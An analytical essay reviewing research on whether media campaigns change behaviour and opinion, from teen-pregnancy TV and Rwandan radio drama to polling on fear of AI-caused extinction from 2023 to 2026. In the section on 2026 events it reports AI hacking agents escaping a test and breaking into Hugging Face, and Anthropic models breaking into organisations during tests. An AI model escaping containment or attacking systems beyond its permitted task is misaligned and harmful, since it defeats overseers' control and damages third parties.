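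Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, argue that something like this happened. In the quarter of markets with the lowest MTV ratings, 7.6 per cent of women and girls were Black, compared with 20.3 per cent in the quarter with the highest. Between 2005 and 2010, births fell by 1.9 per cent a year among white teenagers, 2.9 per cent among Black teenagers and 6.3 per cent among Hispanic teenagers. The recession that began shortly before the series may have widened these differences. When Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner allowed for the differences, the estimated effect mostly disappeared.

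| What the analysis allows for | Change in teenage births per extra rating point for the series | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Original analysis, 2005–2010 | −2.4% | Yes |
| A separate curved trend for each market, 2005–2010 | −1.6% | Yes |
| A separate curved trend for each market, 2001–2012 | −0.8% | No |
| Different responses to unemployment, depending on race, ethnicity and joblessness in 2005 | −0.6% | No |
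| Different changes each quarter, depending on the same three features | About −0.2% | No |

They also repeated the analysis as if the series had begun in each of 11 earlier quarters. In 9 of these tests they found a significant "effect", even though the programme had not yet been made. The tests overlap, and none of the results stays significant after the strictest corrections for multiple tests. But the false effects all point the same way and are about as large as the one estimated for the actual start date.

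Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, answer an earlier version of the critique, which used longer periods and similar imaginary start dates. They note that the critics reproduced all their results. They accept that the trends were not parallel in the mid-2000s, but see a clear extra drop just when *16 and Pregnant* began. They found no significant effect when they tested an imaginary start in 2008 using only their data from before the series. They also argue, reasonably, that anyone who tries enough periods and methods will eventually find one that makes a result go away.

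That argument is weaker against the findings on race and ethnicity. The critics had a specific reason to expect different trends, saw them in the data, and found a smaller effect after accounting for them. They also think the sudden drop depends a good deal on using the year just before the series as the baseline. The original analysis found no effect among Black teenagers, although they watched the series at least as much as white teenagers did.

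Kearney and Levine also cited Google searches and tweets about birth control and abortion as evidence of the programme's influence. In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner found that this link becomes insignificant or negative once the analysis includes weeks without new episodes. The series may still have prevented some births, but the 4.3 per cent estimate is probably much too high, and the evidence is compatible with no effect. The critics contrast Kearney and Levine's design with the one used in Brazil, where exposure varied by both place and time.

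### A radio drama in Rwanda

The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck avoided the problem of trends by deciding who heard the programme she studied. In 1994 Rwandan radio had encouraged the genocide that killed about three-quarters of the country's Tutsi minority. Ten years later LaBenevolencija, a non-governmental organisation, produced a radio soap opera called *Musekeweya*, or *New Dawn*, to promote reconciliation. In it, two fictional communities fall into violence over land and government favours. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace, in defiance of their leaders.

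Paluck's *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* describes a trial of the drama *New Dawn* in 2004 and 2005. She matched 12 communities in pairs and randomly chose one in each pair to hear the drama. The other heard a soap opera about health and AIDS. Forty adults took part in each community, 480 in all. Every month for a year, research assistants brought a stereo and played four 20-minute episodes to the assembled group.

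She wanted to distinguish personal beliefs from perceived norms. A personal belief is what someone thinks is true, such as that violence builds up gradually from small acts. A perceived norm is what someone thinks people do or ought to do, such as speaking up when they disagree with a leader. Kuran's work on hidden opinions suggests that a person can follow a norm without believing in it.

*New Dawn* hardly changed listeners' beliefs, though its writers had filled it with lessons about violence and trauma. The few significant differences were the opposite of what the writers intended. Listeners were less likely than the comparison group to think that people could recover from trauma. In group discussions, they were more likely to blame violence on evil people, a view the drama was meant to discourage.

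Listeners' answers about norms did change. They were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, that it isn't naive to trust others, and that people should talk about painful experiences. They were also less likely to say they would advise their children to marry only within their own regional, religious or ethnic group.

Behaviour changed too. At a party to mark the end of the study, each community received a stereo and recordings of *New Dawn* and had to decide how to share them. Someone usually suggested giving them to the local official. This drew one dissenting opinion in total across the six communities that had heard the health programme, compared with seven across the six that had heard *New Dawn*. People in the *New Dawn* communities also talked more about managing the stereo together.

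Paluck suggests that people resisted the lessons because they contradicted their own experience. Many had seen the violence of 1994 begin suddenly, so they didn't accept the soap opera's message that it had been gradual. She also thinks listening in groups mattered, because people could see their neighbours approve of what the characters did. And she raises the possibility that campaigns change norms most easily when they support ideas that already have some momentum in a society, as intermarriage once had in Rwanda.

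Her division between beliefs and norms is imperfect. She counts "I advise my children" to marry within the group as a statement about norms, but it could equally express the speaker's own opinion. Answers did not change on whether there was mistrust in the community, which was the most direct question about what the community was like. The sample of twelve communities is also small, and the result for behaviour depends on only six pairs of discussions. The safest conclusion is that *New Dawn* changed what people were prepared to say and do in front of their neighbours much more than it changed their explanations of violence.

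### The effect on a million people

Paluck estimated that someone who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of advising their children to marry within the group had a roughly 40 per cent chance after a year of *New Dawn*. In a population of a million such adults, about 400,000 would give this advice instead of 500,000.

The number depends on how common the advice was to begin with. The statistical model that she used, called a probit, assumes that the drama gives everyone the same push on an underlying scale, and such a push changes most answers among people who are close to undecided. If $p_0$ is the share who would give the advice without the drama, the share afterwards is

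$$p_1 = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0) - 0.25\right)$$

where 0.25 is the lower of her estimates of the push, and $\Phi$ is the function that converts a position on a bell curve into a probability.

| Would give the advice without the drama | Would give it after the drama | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 849,000 | 51,000 |
| 500,000 | 401,000 | 99,000 |
| 50,000 | 29,000 | 21,000 |

These figures assume that the whole million listens in groups for a year and responds as the villagers did. If only one adult in ten listened, the difference in the middle row would be about 10,000, unless listeners influenced other people. Paluck found that participants discussed *New Dawn* with people outside the study, but the trial doesn't show whether this changed anyone's mind.

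### News on randomly chosen dates

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, tested whether news coverage could change public discussion of national policy. They recruited 48 American media outlets, most of them small, and had groups of them publish articles on agreed subjects on randomly chosen dates. Editors normally cover a subject when something has happened, so it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to the coverage or to the event. Random dates remove most of that uncertainty.

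The articles led to about 13,166 extra posts on Twitter about the broad policy area over the following week, an increase of about 9 per cent. King and colleagues report an increase of 62.7 per cent because they compare the week's extra posts with a single day's normal volume. Their figure implies a normal volume of about 21,000 posts a day, or 147,000 a week, which is the basis for the 9 per cent. That is a large increase for a few mostly small outlets to produce, and the effect was similar across different groups of people.

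The trial suggests that news coverage can draw attention to a neglected subject without a trigger event. However, the number of posts is a better measure of salience than of concern, and people who post about politics already have some interest in it. A rise in posts over one week also does not show that people will still be thinking about the subject a month later. Outlets could not all use the method at once, because giving more space to one subject leaves less for others.

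### Why catastrophic risk is harder

A character can act out the habits in these studies in a scene, and a viewer can copy them within days. The sober driver gets everyone home the same night, so people soon see that the arrangement works. Someone who becomes worried about nuclear war or an engineered pandemic can vote, give money or write to a politician. A character could do these things on screen too, but a viewer who copied them would rarely see any result, because success would mean that no catastrophe happened.

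A campaign about catastrophic risk would also lack most of the advantages that the Harvard Center for Health Communication lists for its own campaign against drunk driving. The drunk driving message was specific, asked for a modest change and told people what to do instead of what to avoid. Nearly everyone already wanted fewer drunk drivers, and no economic interest opposed the campaign. By contrast, fossil fuel companies have fought climate policy, and even people who agree that nuclear war would be terrible disagree about which weapons to keep.

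Recycling is an intermediate case. After the designated driver campaign, studio and network heads set up the Environmental Media Association, which encouraged writers to show characters recycling. The case study claims that the idea "spread like wildfire", but it gives no figures, and recycling had other supporters. Writers could easily include recycling because it reduced a large public problem to something people do in their kitchens. A series could treat pandemics the same way by showing characters getting vaccinated or staying at home when they are ill, but it is much harder to think of a household habit that would make nuclear war less likely.

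Paluck's explanation for why beliefs didn't change suggests that a drama about a global catastrophe might have more effect on beliefs, because almost nobody has lived through one and fewer memories would conflict with the story. But the new beliefs may also fade easily, much as the attention that *The Day After* drew to nuclear war faded within weeks.

Perceived norms might be a better target if many people privately worry about a risk but keep quiet because they think others would find their worry odd. A series in which ordinary characters discussed the risk and acted on it together could make it easier for viewers to speak up. In Granovetter's terms, more people would appear to have joined already. This would fail if people were quiet because they seldom thought about the risk, and Fiske found that people seldom thought about nuclear war. The characters would also need a plausible action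 to take. The most effective message in Goldwert and colleagues' climate trial encouraged people to act together, so it resembled the designated driver message more than a film about the end of the world.

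## Experiments on how people judge catastrophic risk

Most people already think human extinction would be bad, so campaigners who want the public to care more about it don't have to persuade them of that. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans held this view. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found slightly smaller majorities, between 66 and 70 per cent, in the United States and China. Most of the others called extinction neither good nor bad. It is less clear how people compare extinction with other disasters, or preventing it with other uses of public money.

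### Extinction and near-extinction

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would also end humanity's future.

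Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 people in Britain to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between the second and third.

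Suppose $D$ is how bad it would be for everyone alive to die, and $F$ is how bad it would be to lose the future as well. If every death counts equally, the first catastrophe costs $0.8D$ and extinction costs $D + F$. Extinction is then uniquely bad when

$$0.2D + F > 0.8D, \quad \text{or} \quad F > 0.6D$$

To agree with Parfit, a person has to think the lost future matters more than 60 per cent as much as the deaths. With Parfit's 99 per cent, the threshold would be 98 per cent, so the newer version should make it easier to agree with him. Yet few people agreed without a prompt, either in Britain or in a second study of 855 Americans.

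| What participants considered | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die, no prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

All differences from the first row are statistically significant except the American result for sterility. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually think about the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. Among 28 people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

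The reminder doubled the share in both countries, a large effect for a few sentences. But it told participants directly that humanity would have no future if everyone died, so some may have guessed which answer the researchers expected. The result in the last row is harder to use in a campaign, because it shows that people value a wonderful future when somebody guarantees one. The Americans in the first survey expected the future to be only about as good as the present. A campaign that promised a utopia would also invite Cremer and Kemp's objection that it mixes a warning with one group's idea of how people should live.

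### Extinction and other priorities

People who agree that extinction would be terrible may still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction alone, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another group, who ranked reducing the risk against seven other issues, put it on average below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes.

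The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent, so people's low ranking of extinction wasn't due to a belief that it was almost impossible. When asked how likely it would have to be to become the top priority, they gave medians of 30 and 40 per cent respectively.

Coleman and colleagues tried to change these judgments in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. They said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority, then answered the same question about extinction. As intended, the comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction, from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But it hardly changed how participants chose between spending on preventing extinction and spending on current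 problems.

In the second experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning expected value reasoning, which means multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do. Most could apply it in practice questions. The training didn't change their priorities or their threshold, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent.

People may not hold these priorities firmly. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour a current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the untreated group averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, so a campaigner could cite whichever figure suited the argument. The gap between the two groups is many times larger than the effect of either lesson. The samples may have differed, or the first group may have answered differently because it had just read a description of everyone dying.

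### Large numbers of deaths

The calculation about Parfit's question assumed that every death counts equally, but people may not feel that way. If each additional death affects them less than the one before, 80 per cent of humanity dying will already seem nearly as bad as everyone dying. This could explain part of what Schubert and colleagues found.

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, called this weakening response "psychophysical numbing". In their studies, people thought that saving the same number of lives did more good when fewer people were at risk. For example, saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 would seem better than saving 4,500 out of 250,000.

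The finding has only partly held up. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original studies five times in total, with 4,799 participants. Both repetitions of one study found numbing. All three repetitions of the other found the opposite, a preference for saving the smaller proportion. The researchers discuss possible reasons for the difference, including whether people see the options side by side or judge them separately.

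Charities often conclude that one named victim raises more money than a crowd, but the evidence is mixed. The usual explanation for why one victim would raise more is that people can picture an individual, so they feel more and give more. *Compassion Fade* reports that sympathy and giving were greatest for a single child in need. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* compared appeals about one victim with appeals about many and found no difference in effectiveness.

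Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people in Britain to imagine that they were ministers who could spend up to £100,000 on each flood protection project.

| British lives saved | Average spending per life | Spending on the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 |
| 5 | £2,972 | about £14,900 |
| 32 | £721 | about £23,100 |
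| 10,812 | £7.04 | about £76,100 |

The last row is almost meaningless because spending was limited to £100,000, which would have come to only about £9 a life. Anyone who gave £13,175 for one life would also have exceeded the limit by giving the same amount for each of 32 lives. The step from one life to five is a fairer test, because participants could have spent five times as much but spent 13 per cent more. Even this small increase might be partly sensible, since a flood wall that protects one person may protect the neighbours at little extra cost.

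The same participants also read headlines about people in danger while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Brain responses to British lives weakened as the numbers grew. Responses to lives abroad were strongest for moderate numbers, while responses to possible financial losses increased with the amount. The sample was small, at 25 young adults, and brain activity doesn't determine what people decide, since participants still spent more in total on larger groups.

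These results give campaigners little reason to expect the phrase "eight billion deaths" to have much effect. They also don't support a rule that campaigns should always tell one person's story.

### Fear

The physicists who tried to frighten Americans about the atomic bomb assumed that fear would make people act. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades, mostly with messages about health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who got the message would score higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

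The messages worked better when they stressed that the danger was severe and threatened the reader personally. They also worked better with audiences that included more women, and when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, rather than a repeated one. Efficacy statements also helped. These assure people that they can take the recommended action or that it will work.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, though messages without efficacy statements were weaker. Extreme fear did no worse than moderate fear, contrary to an older theory. But an average across hundreds of samples can easily hide unwelcome results from individual studies. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites a study by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

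The evidence is thinnest on behaviour. *Threatening communication* included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did, and found just six. Across those six, the effect of a threat depended on efficacy. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, but only one measured behaviour, and in that one a frightening flipchart did not increase the uptake of tetanus vaccine.

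A warning about extinction can easily describe a severe danger that threatens everyone, but it is harder to persuade people that they can do anything effective about it. Coleman and colleagues asked people how far various actors could reduce the risk of extinction, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments scored 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0. Someone who believes this may accept the warning and reasonably leave the problem to somebody else. Asking people to write to a legislator should help because it is a single act, but no honest message can promise that it will work. This difficulty may explain why *The Day After* frightened its viewers but, on Schofield and Pavelchak's evidence, reduced their faith in political action.

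### A book talk at Harvard

Experiments on warnings about AI are newer and mostly weaker. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that AI much more capable than people would cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, before the audience asked questions.

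*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the event's audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, and the researchers calculated the mean from the midpoints. It rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

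| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why newcomers moved further. It seems more likely that the arguments were new to them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have responded more to the counterarguments, but the fall in experts' estimates comes from two people. Each may have moved down just one range, so the fall isn't evidence of a general pattern.

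The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already about 50 per cent when they arrived. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5 per cent.

The study had no control group. The audience had just listened to a speaker for an hour and may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. They also answered before they had time to reconsider. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second, the average rise would be too high. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he was the speaker and helped write both the book and the study. These problems don't make the figures wrong, but it would have been better for an independent researcher to collect them.

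The paper's likelihood ratios overstate the strength of the evidence. Among newcomers, nine people moved up and none moved down. If each had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of all nine moving up would be $1/2^9$, or 1 in 512. Kestin and Soares therefore give odds of 512 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. But they compare chance with the explanation that fits the data best, which they could choose only after seeing the answers. The odds also don't show whether the arguments, the speaker's manner or the occasion produced the shift.

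### A packet of warnings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether people think differently about AI after reading descriptions that make it sound human. They found little or no immediate effect. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI.

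The 97 people whose answers Hou and colleagues kept took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society afterwards and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a change than no change, were about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive for views on whether people might lose control of AI, which is central to most arguments about extinction.

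The analysis of this packet compares readers only with their own earlier answers. The question about society was the same in both surveys, so that result is fairly convincing as a measure of immediate change, but the questions about safety testing and loss of control differed between the surveys. If the later questions on testing were more likely to get doubtful answers, readers would seem to have lost confidence even if the packet had no effect. Comparing the Doomsday readers with the other 718 participants, who answered the same surveys after reading neutral explanations of AI, would have largely removed this problem.

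The packet results are weak evidence against the disputed claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already doing. Readers did not become less likely to expect AI to replace human workers, and they did not shift responsibility for harmful mistakes away from the companies that develop or deploy AI. The evidence is weak because the packet covered other societal harms as well as catastrophe, and the survey measured what people expected to happen to jobs, not how much they cared. A better test would be to show people stories about extinction alone and then ask them to divide a fixed budget between preventing extinction and dealing with present harms.

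### Writing oneself into a disaster

A campaign can also try to make a remote danger feel personal. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. It writes an opening from details they supply and suggests how to continue whenever they pause. The stories were about risks other than AI. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, they were set in a future where cuts to science funding had left the writer waiting 14 months for a specialist. In the other, with 894 people, they were set in a future where a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life.

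This study had a stronger design than either study of AI warnings. The researchers randomly assigned people to write such a story, to read an expert's story related to the same issue, or to use the system to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity.

| Outcome | Advantage over reading a story | Advantage over irrelevant writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding feels close | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.80 |
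| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack feels close | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Writing made both issues feel closer, but it substantially changed policy views only on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had more settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. This fits with newcomers at Harvard shifting more. It suggests that a campaign has more influence before an issue becomes familiar and partisan, though two issues are too few to establish a rule, and the experiments used different questions to measure policy support.

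Participants' complaints suggest that it would be difficult to use such stories to warn about larger catastrophes. Some found the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and extinction would be even harder to fit into a story about one's own commute. Others became so absorbed in their personal troubles that they stopped thinking about policy. The method could also make an invented danger feel close, because it doesn't depend on the danger being real.

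### After the questionnaire

None of these experiments on extinction, AI or personal stories included follow-up interviews weeks later, and neither did the 63-country climate trial. The attention that *The Day After* drew soon faded, and Kiley and Vaisey found that most changes in adults' answers don't last, so the 6-point gain at Harvard may not have lasted either.

Follow-up studies are expensive because a fading effect takes many more people to detect. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned for 300 people in each group so that they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. The number needed is roughly

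$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

per group, where $d$ is the size of the difference. If half of an effect of 0.23 had faded after a month, researchers would need about 1,200 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting what remained. They would have to recruit even more at the start, because some would not return.

Counterarguments are a separate problem. Kestin raised objections, but Soares could answer them, and no opponent argued the opposing side. Outside the lecture hall, people who become worried about a risk will hear from companies and politicians who think the worry is exaggerated, as Americans did during the debate over the Kyoto Protocol. Researchers could test whether a change of mind survives counterarguments by sending half the participants a good rebuttal a week after the original message, then interviewing everyone a month later.

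To influence a whole society, a message also has to affect people who never saw it. Researchers questioned only the participants in the experiments on AI and extinction, so these experiments, like Paluck's trial in Rwanda, can't show whether participants persuaded anyone else. Researchers could test this by giving the warning to one randomly chosen member of each household and later interviewing the others without telling them what the study was about.

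## Public concern about extinction from AI, 2023 to 2026

In spring 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a 22-word statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July, the polling company YouGov asked American voters about the statement, and 70 per cent agreed with it. YouGov had no earlier figure to compare this with, so the poll can't show that the statement changed anyone's mind. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, commissioned the poll and had an interest in a high figure.

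Since then, three more campaigns, several alarming incidents and many polls have allowed a better test, though still a messy one.

### Campaigns and accidents

The first campaign was an open letter in March 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement in May. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who continued to develop AI.

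In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares later presented at Harvard. A month later the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports it. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

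Other events raised the subject, though nobody intended them as warnings. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a product in November 2022, and people soon began to wonder what it would do to their jobs. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when the agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew about the break-in at first, according to the Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

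In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of extinction, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of slowing down. These were deliberate warnings, but the people giving them could now point to something that had happened. This fits Tarsney's view that the aftermath of a great event is the easier part to influence.

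### The longest series

The most useful polls are the ones where YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned, alongside the main events.

| Date | Event | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT released | |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | |
| April 2023 | | 46% |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | |
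| November 2023 | | 43% |
| March 2024 | | 39% |
| December 2024 | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | 37% |
| June 2025 | | 43% |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | |
| July 2026 | Employees' letter, Hugging Face break-in | |
| September 2026 | Warnings from Anthropic staff | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |

YouGov (2023) took the first reading, from 20,810 adults, twelve days after the pause letter came out, so the series can't show whether the letter changed concern. The series covers the extinction statement, and it shows no sign of a rise in concern afterwards. Concern was slightly lower when YouGov (2023) asked again in November, and lower still in the YouGov (2024) poll the following March. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a figure for the end of 2024 that is ten points below the first reading.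 That fall is too large to be chance. Some of it may come from a change in the sample, because YouGov questioned all adults in 2023 but only adult citizens in its March 2024 poll.

The rise in 2025, reported by YouGov (2025), is less certain. A poll of this size has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference between two such polls is roughly

$$\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.7$$

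points, and concern rose by 6. If the rise was real, the book, the superintelligence statement and the break-ins cannot explain it, because they all came later.

Concern had grown again by September 2026, but only among liberals and not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61 per cent in the latest poll, while the figure for conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. If moderates fall between the two groups, the national figure is between 44 and 61 per cent. That is clearly above the low point of 2024, but it could be well above the 46 per cent of April 2023 or slightly below it.

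### Agreement and attention

Americans can look very worried about AI or almost indifferent to it, depending on the poll. The figures below come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a Politico survey described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), from an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

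| What respondents said | Share | Pollster and date |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | Politico, September 2026 |
| A high risk of human extinction | 33% | ABC and partners, October 2026 |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Politico, September 2026 |
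| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% | YouGov, August 2025 |

Questions about concern tend to give high figures because they mix how likely people think an outcome is with how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent may still call themselves very concerned. Quinnipiac's respondents also only had to worry that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. In the YouGov poll with the lowest figure, people could choose up to three causes, and 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. Two months earlier, 43 per cent had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

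Differences in poll wording can easily look like changes in public opinion, as two polls about pausing AI development show. In April 2023, 69 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development in a YouGov poll, which told respondents that more than a thousand technology leaders had called for one. In September 2026, after far more alarming news, only 48 per cent favoured a pause in Politico's poll. But Politico offered continued development as the alternative, which 31 per cent chose, and cited no famous supporters, so the two results don't show that support fell.

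The same caution applies to the 70 per cent who endorsed the extinction statement. Voters could agree without giving anything up, and the statement listed AI alongside two dangers that most people already took seriously. The sponsor's influence is hard to separate from the effect of the wording. Even if the pollster is honest, a sponsor can choose questions likely to produce useful answers and choose which answers to publicise. A fair test would compare answers to the same question, asked in the same month, with and without an interested sponsor. Quinnipiac found 73 per cent without an advocacy group as sponsor, so high figures don't depend on having one.

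None of these questions measures how highly people rank the issue against others. In late October 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported Gallup's finding that the economy, healthcare and a war with Iran led voters' priorities. Coleman and colleagues had found a similar gap between what people endorse and what they rank highly.

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes an annual Chapman University survey in which AI harming politics ranked third on a long list of fears and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. But respondents were reacting to fears that the researchers named, and neither of these two is about extinction.

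Kobe Yank-Jacobs, in a conversation in the online magazine The Argument, worried that only a crisis would make AI a prominent issue. The Hugging Face break-in was a trigger event for people who follow technology, but most voters lost nothing from it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reports, 69 per cent said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, but people can follow a story without letting it influence their vote, especially during a war.

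### What could have moved opinion in 2026

Very few pollsters asked the same question before and after the break-in. Reuters/Ipsos did, about AI in general. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in the poll that ended on 20 September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. With about 1,300 respondents in each poll, chance could produce a difference of nearly 4 points. If the rise was real, it fits the September warnings better than the break-in, because the August poll also came after the break-in.

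Quinnipiac found in late September that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The break-ins, the employees' letter and the September warnings all came between those two polls, so they must have had little effect on people's expectations for their own lives. Someone could still come to fear extinction, however, without expecting any harm from AI in an ordinary week.

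British evidence points more directly to the warnings. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four people, and about a third of those aged 18 to 34, said that warnings about AI had led them to use it less or give it up. Opinium's Priya Minhas thought the warnings from inside the industry were changing behaviour as well as attitudes. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also describes growing worry around the time of the warnings. These polls are good evidence that Britons had heard the warnings, but weaker evidence that they changed their behaviour, because nobody compared their answers with records of their AI use and people who already disliked chatbots may have cited the warnings as a more respectable reason.

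Concern about extinction from AI was similar across six countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Politico's polling in Britain, Germany, France, Spain, Canada and the United States, reports that 55 to 65 per cent of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 45 to 51 per cent supported a pause. The countries have different governments and different politicians talking about AI, so a shared cause seems likely, such as AI products, films or international news. The polls were all taken in the same three days, so they cannot show whether concern had risen.

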